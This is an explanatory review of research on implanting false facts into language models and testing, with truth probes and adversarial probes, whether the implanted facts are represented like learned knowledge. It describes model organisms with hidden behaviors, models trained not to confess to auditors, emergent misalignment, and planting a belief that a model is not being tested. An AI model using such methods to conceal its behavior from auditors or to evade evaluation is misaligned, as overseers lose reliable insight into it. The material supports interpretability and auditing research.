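# Criteria for judging whether implanted knowledge is represented like naturally learned knowledge

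## What does it mean for implanted knowledge to be represented like learned knowledge?

A large language model learns most of its facts in pretraining, the long first phase of training in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Facts learned this way are called natural facts. Researchers can also implant a claim in a finished model by stating it in the prompt, directly editing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), or training the model further. Such a claim is called an implanted fact, whether it is true or false. When implanting works, the model answers questions in line with the claim. It may still represent the claim differently from natural facts, so checking for a difference requires examining the model's internal states as well as its answers.

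The running example comes from *Believe It or Not*, in which Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to accept the false claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F. Recipes usually call for about 350°F. The model was also trained to accept that bakers use frozen butter, a quarter cup of vanilla extract, olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. A question about oven temperature therefore tests only one of these claims.

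### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, and each activation is 8,192 numbers long. Each layer adds to the activation from the layer before, and the last layer's activation determines the probabilities for the next token. Any representation the model forms of the sentence "cakes bake at 450°F" is in these vectors.

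An activation *h* is a vector with thousands of entries, and a direction is another vector *w* with the same number of entries. The dot product *w·h*, the sum of the products of their matching entries, measures how far *h* lies along *w*. If true statements tend to score high on some *w* and false statements low, a threshold on *w·h* can sort them, and researchers say that the model represents truth linearly. A truth probe is a classifier that fits *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. Researchers can also use a direction to steer the model, by adding a multiple of *w* to the activation and observing how the output changes.

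A probe that separates two sets of statements shows that the information distinguishing them is present and easy to read, but not that the model uses it.

### Three ways to implant a fact

Slocum and colleagues compared strong versions of the main methods for implanting knowledge. For prompting, they had another model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, write 20 system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation), each meant to make the false fact as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the false fact is present only while the prompt is in the text the model is reading.

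Knowledge editing changes the weights directly to alter one association. Slocum and colleagues used a method called AlphaEdit, which first searches for a layer that recall of the old fact depends on. It then computes a change Δ to one weight matrix *W* in that layer, so that the activation for the subject (the best temperature for baking a cake) leads to the new object (450°F). To protect everything else, it requires that Δ*K* = 0, where the columns of *K* are activations from a large sample of ordinary text. Then (*W* + Δ)*K* equals *WK*, so the layer responds to those inputs as before.

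An edit of this kind needs a short subject and a short object, but the implanted facts in the study were stories several paragraphs long. Slocum and colleagues had to split each story into single-sentence claims. They report that shorter claims lost their connection to the rest of the story, while longer ones blurred the representation that the edit relied on. If knowledge editing did poorly in their comparison, this mismatch is probably part of the reason.

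Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) trains the model further on many machine-written documents that take the fact for granted. The first step is to write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact holds, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. Slocum and colleagues call this a universe context. It includes consequences because they are often unclear from the claim alone. For example, if gravity followed an inverse cube law, the year might be a different length, or something might keep it the same. A language model then uses the universe context to list types of document (textbooks, news articles, academic papers), come up with ideas for particular documents, and write the documents, which it criticizes and revises once.

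The result is 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or some 20 million tokens on a single topic. Slocum and colleagues mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document. They mask the tag so that the training objective ignores it, and the model learns what tends to follow the tag without learning to produce it. Without the web pages and the tag, the finetuned model mentions the implanted fact when it isn't relevant, a side effect known as salience. The training resembles pretraining, except that it starts from a model already tuned for conversation and updates only a small set of added weights.

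For one set of tests, they changed the recipe: they put 20 false and 20 true facts into a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and left out the web pages to save compute.

A newer method combines prompting with SDF. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) finetune one model on documents about up to ten thousand facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a marked slot of the prompt. They then fill the slot with a fact the model was not trained on. They want the model to treat the new fact as something it already knows, "instead of role-playing a model that just believes the fact." They count it as a failure if the model answers that "the provided facts say" cakes bake at 450°F, even though the temperature matches the fact they supplied.

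### Four grades of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues sorted 24 false facts into four categories according to roughly how hard they expected it would be to implant each one.

Egregious facts contradict basic science or history, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The cake story is also in this category, presumably because of the boiling water and vinegar, since the oven setting alone may not seem egregious. Subtle facts sound technical and plausible but turn out to be false when checked, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals its own cracks by absorbing methane from the air. Facts from before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, are conceivable events that did not happen, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to LIV Golf in 2022. They conflict with some of the training text but with nothing fundamental. Facts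 from after the cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025, conflict with nothing in the training data.

The word "false" fits that last category somewhat awkwardly. A model with no record of January 2025 has no stored truth for the implanted claim to replace. If a test did pick out the Indonesian claim as unusual, it could hardly be because the model had already learned the truth.

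Slocum and colleagues also assessed plausibility more finely, by giving the original model two-option questions and recording the log-probability it assigned to the false option. This log-probability predicted fairly well how firmly SDF would later implant the fact, with an r² near 0.6 on most of their measures. The model's own 1-to-10 ratings of each claim's plausibility predicted this less well.

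### Three senses of "represented alike"

Saying that the model represents 450°F like a natural fact may mean only that it represents the claim as true. To test this, a researcher first uses facts unrelated to cakes to find a direction that separates ordinary true statements from ordinary false ones. The implanted temperature should fall on the true side of that direction and, if the new belief has replaced the old one, 350°F should fall on the false side. This tests only one property, so the implanted claim could pass and still differ from natural facts in every other respect.

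It may instead mean that the same machinery stores and uses the claim. Pretraining stores the link between France and Paris in certain layers and components, and the model retrieves it at certain token positions. If the model retrieves the implanted 450°F figure by the same route, interfering with those components should disturb it about as much as it would disturb a natural fact. Shared machinery wouldn't show that the model takes the claim to be true, since a model can recall the saying that people use only a tenth of their brains, perhaps by exactly the means it uses for Paris, and still call it a myth.

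The most demanding reading is that nothing inside the model distinguishes the implanted fact from a natural one. A researcher may train on implanted facts themselves to find any direction *w* that separates them from natural ones, and the claim survives only if every such search does no better than chance. In practice, researchers can only test a weaker claim. Slocum and colleagues ask whether implanted facts are *linearly* indiscriminable from true statements, which leaves more complicated patterns unexamined. A failed search is also only as informative as it was thorough, because a badly chosen layer or too few training examples would produce the same null result as real equivalence.

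### Marks of falsity and marks of origin

If a probe separates the cake claim from natural facts, the model may represent 450°F as wrong. It could just as well represent only that the claim came from an odd batch of documents late in training, which has no bearing on whether the claim is right. Slocum and colleagues caution that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claim.

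Implanted knowledge could carry a mark of its origin for several reasons. Machine-written text has its own distribution of words. Earlier work that Slocum and colleagues cite found that activations also carry a linear trace of how recently training covered something, and an implanted fact always comes last. Slocum and colleagues' own documents tended to present the fact as unexpected but true, so words of surprise appeared in them far more often than in web text. Asking the finetuned model whether it had any surprising beliefs often brought out the implanted fact.

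If true facts are implanted through the same pipeline as false ones, a probe cannot distinguish the two by detecting synthetic text alone. This is a good control but perhaps not a complete one, because documents written to support a falsehood may be more emphatic than documents written to support a truth, and a probe could use that difference to identify the false facts.

For some purposes, a sign that knowledge was implanted is itself a problem. Slocum and colleagues note that a sufficiently capable model that knew about SDF could doubt a text because it looked synthetic. When they asked the original Llama model to rate how synthetic the training documents seemed, it rated those on most topics as highly synthetic, although training on the same documents still changed its answers.

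### The matched comparison

The ideal comparison would be with a second model, pretrained from scratch on text in which every recipe gave 450°F. Slocum and colleagues describe the edit they would like to achieve as akin to pretraining on an edited corpus. Repeating pretraining for each test fact would cost far too much, so researchers have to compare the implanted fact with natural facts in the existing model, and the choice of natural facts matters a lot.

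A matched comparison judges an implanted fact against natural facts of similar topic, frequency, recency and plausibility. The cake claim is compared with other facts about baking, since a probe could otherwise learn to detect the topic. Frequency is harder to match because few natural facts about ovens are the focus of 20 million tokens of training text, and a model may represent a widely repeated fact differently from one that appears in only a few places. To match recency, the comparison uses natural facts that appeared late in training. To match plausibility, it uses surprising natural facts, such as that a day on Venus is longer than its year, because a claim may stand out for being strange rather than for being implanted.

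Matching settles which facts to compare. A good test also needs five groups of statements.

| Group | Example | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural true | Yeast makes bread dough rise | The pattern for an ordinary fact |
| Natural false | Salt makes bread dough rise | The pattern for a statement the model rejects |
| Implanted true | A correct baking fact, put in by SDF | The traces of implanting without falsity |
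| Implanted false | Cakes bake at 450°F, put in by SDF | The case in question |
| Merely pretended | The model says 450°F because an instruction tells it to | The pattern for going along with a claim |

Implanted true and implanted false statements have the same origin, so a difference in how the model represents them suggests an effect of falsity. Implanted true and natural true statements, if well matched, differ only in origin. Existing studies use parts of this design. Slocum and colleagues compared 20 false and 20 true implanted facts with 20 facts they had not implanted, though the model had no comparable recent training on those 20. Sutradhar and Roger paired every false fact in their collection with a true counterpart, and included documents about true facts in training so that the slot in the prompt would not itself become a sign of falsehood.

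The pretended group is easy to overlook, but Slocum and colleagues have evidence for including it. They told a model to pretend that a false universe context was true, and it did well on direct questions. It did worse only when they also told it to scrutinize its reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model on conversations under an instruction that called the facts false and required the model to act as if they were true. The implanted belief disappeared when they removed the instruction. They propose that training had altered something like a role-playing part of the model and left its ordinary truthful answers unchanged. This is a conjecture about the model's internals based on its behavior, but the results do show that a model can take in a great deal of text asserting a claim without adopting the claim.

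### Why the inside has to be realistic

Researchers often implant facts to create model organisms, which are models given a known belief or flaw so that methods for studying models can be tested on them. An auditing method, for example, is supposed to uncover what a model hides or wrongly believes. Nobody has a list of a deployed model's hidden flaws to score the method against, so researchers plant a flaw and check whether the audit finds it.

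SDF is a common way to implant knowledge. Of the 33 model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), 20 have false facts implanted by SDF. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviors, some by training on demonstrations of the behavior and others by SDF on documents describing it. An automated investigator then tried to identify each behavior, and succeeded most easily on the SDF models. Tools that read or alter activations raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on SDF models that had gone through a basic round of training not to confess, but made almost no difference on the models trained from demonstrations. Those tools would have looked more effective on a benchmark made up only of SDF models.

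Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, state the assumption behind all such work, that model organisms resemble deployed models closely enough for findings to carry over. They propose that builders check whether an organism's activations, as well as its behavior, are natural. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to check both. The researchers trained 61 small models to show one of three quirks, one of which was a set of eight false facts about baking cakes. They tuned the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but how easily interpretability tools could read the quirk still varied widely with the training method. When they trained a fresh model on an organism's outputs to pass on its quirk, one tool's average accuracy fell from 41.1% to 16.3%. Models that behaved alike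 could therefore differ internally, though these have only about a billion parameters and larger ones may behave differently.

How closely implanted knowledge must match learned knowledge depends on its use. A benchmark for auditing tools needs model organisms without traces of the synthetic text used to implant the knowledge, because a tool that finds a planted fact through those traces may find nothing in a model that acquired its flaw naturally. Sutradhar and Roger consider a different use, making a model believe during a safety test that it is not being tested. For that purpose, traces of synthetic text do little harm as long as the model believes the claim, acts on it and does not treat the traces as a clue.

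## Do truth probes trained on ordinary facts read implanted facts as true?

Truth probes trained on ordinary facts usually classify an implanted claim as true and the claim it replaced as false, unless the implanted claim is wildly implausible. However, they give much the same result when a prompt merely states the false claim, so passing this test is weaker evidence of belief than it first seems.

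### How to build a truth probe

Most of the studies below use the datasets from *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), its way of fitting a probe, or both. Some earlier truth probes had failed on statements containing "not", which suggested that they had picked up something that merely accompanies truth. Marks and Tegmark therefore wrote simple statements from templates, on topics the model was very likely to know. One set places cities in countries, another translates Spanish words, and others compare numbers. They also wrote negated versions and sentences that join two claims with "and" or "or".

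The first step is to run the model on each statement and record the activation at one token. To find out which token to use, Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and had it answer TRUE or FALSE. They then swapped in single activations from a run with Toronto in place of Chicago and measured how far each swap pushed the answer towards TRUE. Swaps at the statement's last word and full stop had a strong effect, although the city's name comes much earlier. Marks and Tegmark took this to mean that the model stores a summary of the statement's truth there. Later studies also read the final token.

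The second step is to fit the probe. The usual method, logistic regression, looks for a direction *w* and a constant *b* such that

p = σ(*w·h* + *b*), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function σ only squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. Marks and Tegmark proposed a simpler method, mass-mean probing, which needs no fitting at all. It averages the activations of the true statements to get μ⁺, averages those of the false statements to get μ⁻, and sets *w* = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

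Marks and Tegmark objected that logistic regression can fail to find the truth direction when that direction overlaps slightly with the direction for another property, such as formality. Logistic regression tilts the probe direction *w* away from truth to cancel out the formality, which helps it separate the true and false training statements. Mass-mean probing avoids this tilt by setting *w* to the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements. The tilt is useful when new statements come from the same source as the training statements, and mass-mean probing can add it by using σ(*w*ᵀΣ⁻¹*h*), where *h* is a statement's activation and Σ is the covariance of the activations within the two classes. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes generalized to new topics about as well as other kinds, and that their directions had more effect on the model's answers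 when used to alter its activations.

The last step is to freeze *w* and *b* and apply them to statements on other topics, including the implanted claims. Freezing matters because a probe that has never encountered an implanted fact cannot have learned the peculiarities of implanted facts. (Training a probe on implanted facts is a different and harsher test.)

A frozen probe is useful only if truth has roughly the same direction across topics, which isn't always the case. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, while LLaMA-2-70B had a common direction for both. The directions for statements about cities and for their negations were nearly at right angles. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent something like close association. Beijing and China are closely associated both in "Beijing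 is in China", which is true, and in "Beijing is not in China", which is false. They therefore trained some probes on plain and negated statements together, so that association wouldn't help the probes tell true from false.

### The implanted belief rate

Slocum and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on final-token activations from layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B. They took their 200 training statements from DBpedia14, a dataset that sorts descriptions of real entities into 14 categories such as company, artist and plant. Each statement is a short exchange in which the user gives a description, such as one of a Colombian airline, and two categories, and the assistant picks one. The statement is true if the assistant picks the right category and false otherwise. They fitted the probe on the edited model, so a general shift in activations caused by the editing should not by itself have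 made the probe inaccurate. They also checked that the probe worked on Marks and Tegmark's datasets.

They then wrote 40 two-option questions for each implanted fact. For the cake fact, the options would be 350°F and 450°F, and completing the question with each option gives two statements. The implanted belief rate is the share of questions on which the probe gets both statements wrong, classifying 450°F as true and 350°F as false. This measure is fairly strict, because a probe that classified statements at random would score 25%, and one that classified both temperatures as true would score zero. A low rate could therefore mean that the model treats the implanted claim as false, or that it treats both claims as acceptable.

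Facts implanted by prompting and by SDF both had high rates in most domains, except the egregious category, where the rates fell. Slocum and colleagues do not list AlphaEdit, which edits the weights directly, among the methods that pass, and they describe this kind of mechanistic editing as performing poorly across all their evaluations. High rates are the weakest evidence of implantation for events after the knowledge cutoff. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising true events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the unedited model often already found the false alternative more plausible. These rates mean little unless they are compared with the unedited model's rate.

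For a second version of the test, Slocum and colleagues wrote 40 conversations per fact in which the assistant answers in a sentence that fits the truth, and 40 in which the answer fits the implanted claim. On these, the rates for prompting and SDF were more moderate, and the unedited model's rate was also high. The unedited model has no implanted belief to detect, so its high rate must largely reflect probe errors. Slocum and colleagues suspect that a probe trained on multiple-choice answers works poorly on conversation. The wording of the answers may also have contributed. Their example of a false answer names the inverse *square* law but gives the formula for an inverse cube. That could be an error in the write-up, but if the test conversations contained the same contradiction, it's hard to know how the probe should have classified them.

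### Facts stated in a prompt pass too

In a summary of their work, Slocum and colleagues say that if a probe correctly identifies implanted claims as false, the model in some sense knows the truth even when its answers don't show it. If the probe makes many errors, they say, this suggests that the model genuinely believes the claims.

Prompted facts are a problem for the second half of this rule. One implanted claim was that Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022, when they had rejected it. Slocum and colleagues told each model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer according to what it actually believed. The SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed, by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model answered that it had been defeated. Models generally abandoned prompted facts under this kind of pressure, yet the probe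 had classified most of those facts as true. Slocum and colleagues write in their introduction that prompted beliefs have internal representations distinct from those of genuine knowledge. The standard probe does not support that claim, which has to rest on their other tests.

The training statements may be part of the reason. In the DBpedia14 exchanges, the user supplies a description, and the assistant's answer is right if it fits that description. A model can often classify the Colombian airline correctly without knowing anything beyond the description. A probe trained on these exchanges could therefore partly learn to detect answers that agree with the prompt. If a prompt presents 450°F as correct, "450°F" is such an answer. This would shift the results in the observed direction, but it can't fully explain them, since the same probe worked on plain statements about cities and numbers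 with no supporting text.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) also provides direct evidence that truth directions depend on context. It measured how the scores of three kinds of probe changed in four language models when a sentence followed text that supported or contradicted it. The scores rose or fell depending on the preceding text, and moving a premise along the probe's direction partly moved a related conclusion too. If a prompted claim works like a premise, the probe is measuring whether the 450°F claim is true *given the prompt*, and a high score is correct in the same way that a reader can be correct about what is true in a novel.

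Slocum and colleagues also ran the standard probe with the scrutiny instruction in place. The instruction lowered the rate at which the probe classified prompted facts as true more than it did for SDF facts, which restores some of the difference that the ordinary test misses. This doesn't show that the model had disbelieved the prompted facts all along, because I would expect the same pattern either way. A prompted fact is supported only by a passage in the context, which the instruction directly undercuts, while an SDF fact is supported by the weights, where an instruction has less effect. Natural facts tested under the same instruction would be a useful comparison, because telling the model to distrust its training might lower their scores too.

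### Other models and neighbouring beliefs

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, had earlier run a version of the test on SDF models. They turned to probes because the models' behavior was inconsistent. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, used that law to solve a physics problem. But when they showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was real, it chose the inverse square law. They hoped a probe would be less sensitive to such changes in context.

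They built a difference-of-means probe at a middle layer of Haiku from 200 pairs of correct and incorrect Spanish translations. It averaged 95% accuracy on the city and number statements. For Llama 3.3 70B they built the probe from DBpedia14, because that probe generalized better. Both probes classified many statements of the implanted claims as true and many statements of the original facts as false. When an implanted claim was paired with the original fact, the probes generally scored the implanted claim higher. This comparison has an advantage over Slocum and colleagues' rate because it is unaffected by a shift that raises every score equally. It is also an easier test to pass, because the implanted claim can score higher than the original fact even when the probe classifies both as false.

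*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum popular with AI safety researchers, reports probe scores for three of Wang and colleagues' most implausible facts. The author trained Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on 40,000 to 80,000 synthetic documents per fact. The mass-mean probe was trained on the Spanish translations and their negations, and its mean accuracy on other topics was 93.5% in the larger model. The table shows the probe's output for each implanted claim, on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true).

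| Implanted claim | 3B before | 3B after | 8B before | 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| A new dwarf planet found in 2024 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Results in mathematics depend on location | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.94 |

All the scores rose, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the probe classifies the claim as true. In the 8B model, the cake claim gained 0.38 and still ended just below 0.5. The dwarf planet claim scored 0.85 or more before any training, so its high final score is almost no evidence about the effect of SDF. In an unmodified model, the probe gave 0.68 to the claim that arithmetic varies from place to place, so it is a rough measure at best.

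The author also wrote 20 statements for each fact that should become more likely if it were true, along with their negations. For example, if a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024, schools might have updated their science curricula by 2025. Training on the cake fact raised the scores of related statements by 0.27 on average in the 3B model. In the 8B model it lowered them by 0.02, even though the score of the cake claim itself rose sharply. Only the mathematics fact had the expected effect in the 8B model, raising the scores of related statements by 0.16 and lowering those of their negations by 0.26. The changes spread more widely in the 3B model, but they also affected unrelated statements, whose scores should have stayed the same.

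Related statements with low starting scores rose the most, and negations with high starting scores fell the most. The author concludes that extreme confidence does not make a belief stable. But the pattern might just reflect how far each score could move, since a score of 0.05 has much more room to rise than a score of 0.8.

Training also made the probe worse at separating true from false statements about ordinary facts. In the untouched 8B model, plainly true statements had an average probe score of 0.90 and plainly false ones 0.02. After training on the three implanted facts, this gap shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78, and refitting the probe did not restore it. The author attributes the drop specifically to training on false facts, because training on travel bookings or ordinary helpful conversations left the gap intact. But training on mathematics problems, which did not involve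 teaching the model falsehoods, reduced the gap to 0.75, a larger drop than the cake documents caused. Synthetic documents about *true* facts would have been a better control.

### Models playing a character

If a probe only tracked what the model was about to assert, it should give high scores to the beliefs of any character the model plays. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Sturgeon, Africa and Black tested this with ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five generic characters from particular eras. For each, they collected 120 false claims that the character would have believed, such as that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They compared these with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Since both sets are false, any difference in probe scores should come from the character's beliefs.

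They induced the characters in some models with a detailed prompt, and in others with up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life that never gave a name. They finetuned a third group on 300 answers written in character. They also used Open Character Training, which trains a model to match a written description of a character's voice and worldview, and then trains it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas too.

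The probes were logistic regressions trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They retrained the probe for each finetuned model and used the original model's probe for prompted models. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first column of numbers is the rise in probe score over the original model. The other columns give how often the model stood by a false claim when challenged, and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering a further question.

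| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims from the other two. Its probe figure comes from denials of historical atrocities and endorsements of the people responsible, and its behavioral figures cover a wider range of falsehoods.

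Finetuning on in-character answers made models play the character convincingly but barely changed the probe's scores. The finetuned models adopted the character's identity 98.4% of the time, and a judge model rated their answers to open questions 86.8 out of 100 for being in character. Prompted models adopted the identity every time, but their answers were rated only 59.0. Prompting also had little effect on the probe's scores. It made the character's own beliefs score slightly better than the matched falsehoods, but nowhere near well enough for the probe to classify them as true.

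This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' result on the same model, where prompted facts passed. But their prompts argued for the fact being tested, whereas a prompt describing Darwin's life and manner need not mention the aether, so the model has to work out what Darwin would have thought. The studies also used different layers and different training statements, and one counted complete reversals while the other measured average shifts. Slocum and colleagues put the test statements in the assistant's turn and Sturgeon and colleagues put them in the user's turn, but Sturgeon and colleagues found that switching to the assistant's turn made no significant difference. Running both kinds of prompt through one probe would show how much the prompts matter. For now, it seems that a probe often reads a claim as true when the model has been given a detailed case for it, but not when the model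 is playing a character who believes it.

### Is it truth that the probe measures?

A probe trained on ordinary facts could rely on something other than truth to separate true statements from false ones. Ordinary true statements are more likely than false ones to appear in text, they fit better with everything else the model has learned, and the model is more likely to assert them.

The most worrying possibility for implanted facts is that a truth probe detects likely text instead of truth. Marks and Tegmark measured how closely a statement's truth tracked the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it. For plain statements about Spanish words the correlation was 0.95, so a probe for likely text would have looked like an excellent truth probe. For the negated versions it was −0.89. For example, the model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence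 false. Negated statements can therefore separate truth from likelihood. As a further check, they added a set of non-factual texts with likely or unlikely endings.

SDF almost by definition makes the implanted claim likely text, since the model reads thousands of documents in which cakes bake at 450°F. Wang and colleagues trained their Haiku probe on the plain Spanish translations, where truth and likelihood are hardest to tell apart (at least in LLaMA-2-70B). The probe's good accuracy on number comparisons is somewhat reassuring, but truth and likelihood are also correlated, at 0.85, in the city statements they used. Testing the negation of each implanted claim would be a simple improvement. If the model represents 450°F as true, the probe's score for "professional bakers do not bake cakes at 450°F" should move to the false side. A probe that tracks likelihood or association could easily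 score both the claim and its negation high.

The LessWrong post comes close to this by including negations of the related statements. If the scores worked like probabilities, the scores for a statement and its negation would add up to 1. In the 3B model, the average scores added up to 0.88 before cake training and 1.09 afterwards, because the related statements rose by 0.27 while their negations fell by only 0.06. Some of the increase therefore seems to be a general rise in scores for sentences on the topic, whether or not they are negated.

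Plausibility also affects the scores. After finetuning on answers in character, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on Sturgeon and colleagues' scale, against 0.86 for claims that were true both in the characters' time and today. Training had added only 0.05, so the false beliefs must have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement, even though nobody had implanted them. They are errors that educated people once believed, and the probe scores them higher because they sound reasonable. Plausibility could also explain some of the difference between egregious and subtle implanted facts.

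Wording can also change a probe's result. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested more than 2,000 probes on four model families. For every probing method and dataset, true and false statements became harder to separate as their wording became less like pretraining text. An implanted claim could therefore fail because its phrasing is unfamiliar, and SDF could help it pass partly by making the phrasing familiar. *Truth-value judgment in language models* found that irrelevant context also had a sizeable effect on a sentence's score.

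The choice of layer can matter just as much. Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on plain text and applied them to statements inside a chat format. At layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B, the probes scored a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, but at layers 24 to 30 they did no better than chance. Slocum and colleagues used layer 35, not far above that range, although they trained their probe on chat exchanges and so avoided the most obvious mismatch between training and test data.

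Finetuning can also rotate the truth direction. The cosine between the truth directions before and after training averaged 0.82 for finetuning on answers in character and 0.40 for Open Character Training, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are at right angles. Even 0.40 is far above chance, since random directions in 8,192 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01. But a probe fitted before such training could give wrong readings afterwards, and researchers could easily mistake the error for a change of belief. One result did depend on which probe was used. After Open Character Training, modern truths that the character would have rejected scored lower on the retrained probe, but the original probe did not confirm the drop.

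There is better evidence against the idea that the probe merely detects what the model would say. Models playing Darwin asserted his beliefs fluently, but the probe's output hardly changed. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to distinguish false claims the character would endorse from false claims it would not, and its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). However, they accept that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Since the story behind an implanted fact is written to be coherent, SDF would raise a coherence score whether or not the model represented the claim as true.

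## Can a probe be trained to tell implanted facts from natural ones?

A probe can usually learn to detect implanted falsehoods, unless they are quite plausible. It detects many false claims of the kinds that a standard truth probe classifies as true. However, it can use any trace that implanting leaves in the activations, so the model may well believe a fact that the probe detects as implanted.

### Why this test is stricter

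Researchers freeze a standard truth probe before applying it to implanted facts. For an adversarial probe, they include implanted facts in the training set and label them by whether they are actually true. In the cake story, 450°F is labelled "false" and 350°F is labelled "true", whatever the model now answers. Training can settle on any direction that reproduces these labels.

In principle, a claim that fails the standard test also fails this one. If the frozen direction already puts 450°F on the false side and 350°F on the true side, the search could return that same direction. But a claim can pass the standard test and still fail this one, because it can look true along the frozen direction and be distinguishable from natural facts along another.

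### Why the probe needs unfamiliar topics

Activations have so many dimensions that some direction will fit almost any set of labels, including meaningless ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, which Slocum and colleagues used for this test, each activation is 4,096 numbers long. Suppose a researcher records the activations of 4,097 statements and labels each statement +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A probe reproduces the labels exactly if

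*w·h*ᵢ + *b* = *y*ᵢ for every statement *i*,

where *h*ᵢ is the activation and *y*ᵢ the label. That makes 4,097 linear equations in 4,097 unknowns, namely the 4,096 entries of *w* and the constant *b*. The equations have a solution for every possible set of labels if the points are in general position, which here means that no point lies in the flat space running through the others. The probe then scores 100% on its training statements although there was nothing to learn.

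Adding statements solves this only slowly. Cover's function-counting theorem, which *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) restates, counts the labellings of *N* points in general position that a plane through the origin can separate in *M* dimensions:

C(*N*, *M*) = 2 × [(*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *M*−1)],

where (*n* choose *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* items out of *n*. If *N* is no larger than *M*, the result is 2^*N*, which is every possible labelling. A probe with a constant *b* doesn't have to pass through the origin. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) shows that this freedom counts as one extra dimension, so *M* is 4,097 here. Even with 8,194 statements, a plane could separate exactly half of all labellings.

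The formula is easy to check for points in a plane, where *M* is 3. A straight line can separate all 8 labellings of three points that aren't in a row, but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four points. If the four points are the corners of a square, no line can separate the two labellings in which opposite corners match and neighbouring corners differ.

Real activations cluster by topic and wording, which can reduce the number of labellings a probe can fit perfectly, but a perfect fit to the training facts is still worthless as evidence. The probe has to work on facts from topics it was not trained on. If only a few statements about cakes are held back, a probe trained on dozens of others could have learned that "450°F" goes with "false". If a probe trained on no cake statements still succeeds on them, it must have found something that the implanted cake claim shares with implanted claims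 about, say, gravity and Kansas.

### What the adversarial probe caught

Slocum and colleagues ran this test on their Llama 3.1 8B model with 20 false and 20 true implanted facts, plus 20 facts they had not implanted, for 60 topics in total. They trained linear probes on layer 15 activations to separate true from false statements on 59 topics and tested them on the remaining one. If they used 40 two-option questions per fact, as in their standard test, each probe had 4,720 training statements. By Cover's formula, a linear probe could separate nearly every labelling of that many points in general position, so only the result on the held-out topic is informative.

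The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the SDF-implanted facts from after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five from before it, but no facts implanted by other methods. They caught the prompted facts even though these had mostly passed the standard probe. This is Slocum and colleagues' best evidence that prompted beliefs differ internally from genuine knowledge. But a prompted fact comes with a long persuasive text in the context, and the probes may have learned to detect the effect of that text.

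A probe for falsity would be expected to miss after-cutoff facts, since the model has no stored truth for them to contradict. The "false" label is also doubtful for at least one of these facts, because the published list includes an event that did happen, the shooting of two Minnesota legislators in June 2025. The entry may give the true version of that story by mistake. The misses are still informative, because if documents written to support falsehoods shared a telltale style, the probe could have used it to detect these facts too, and it evidently didn't.

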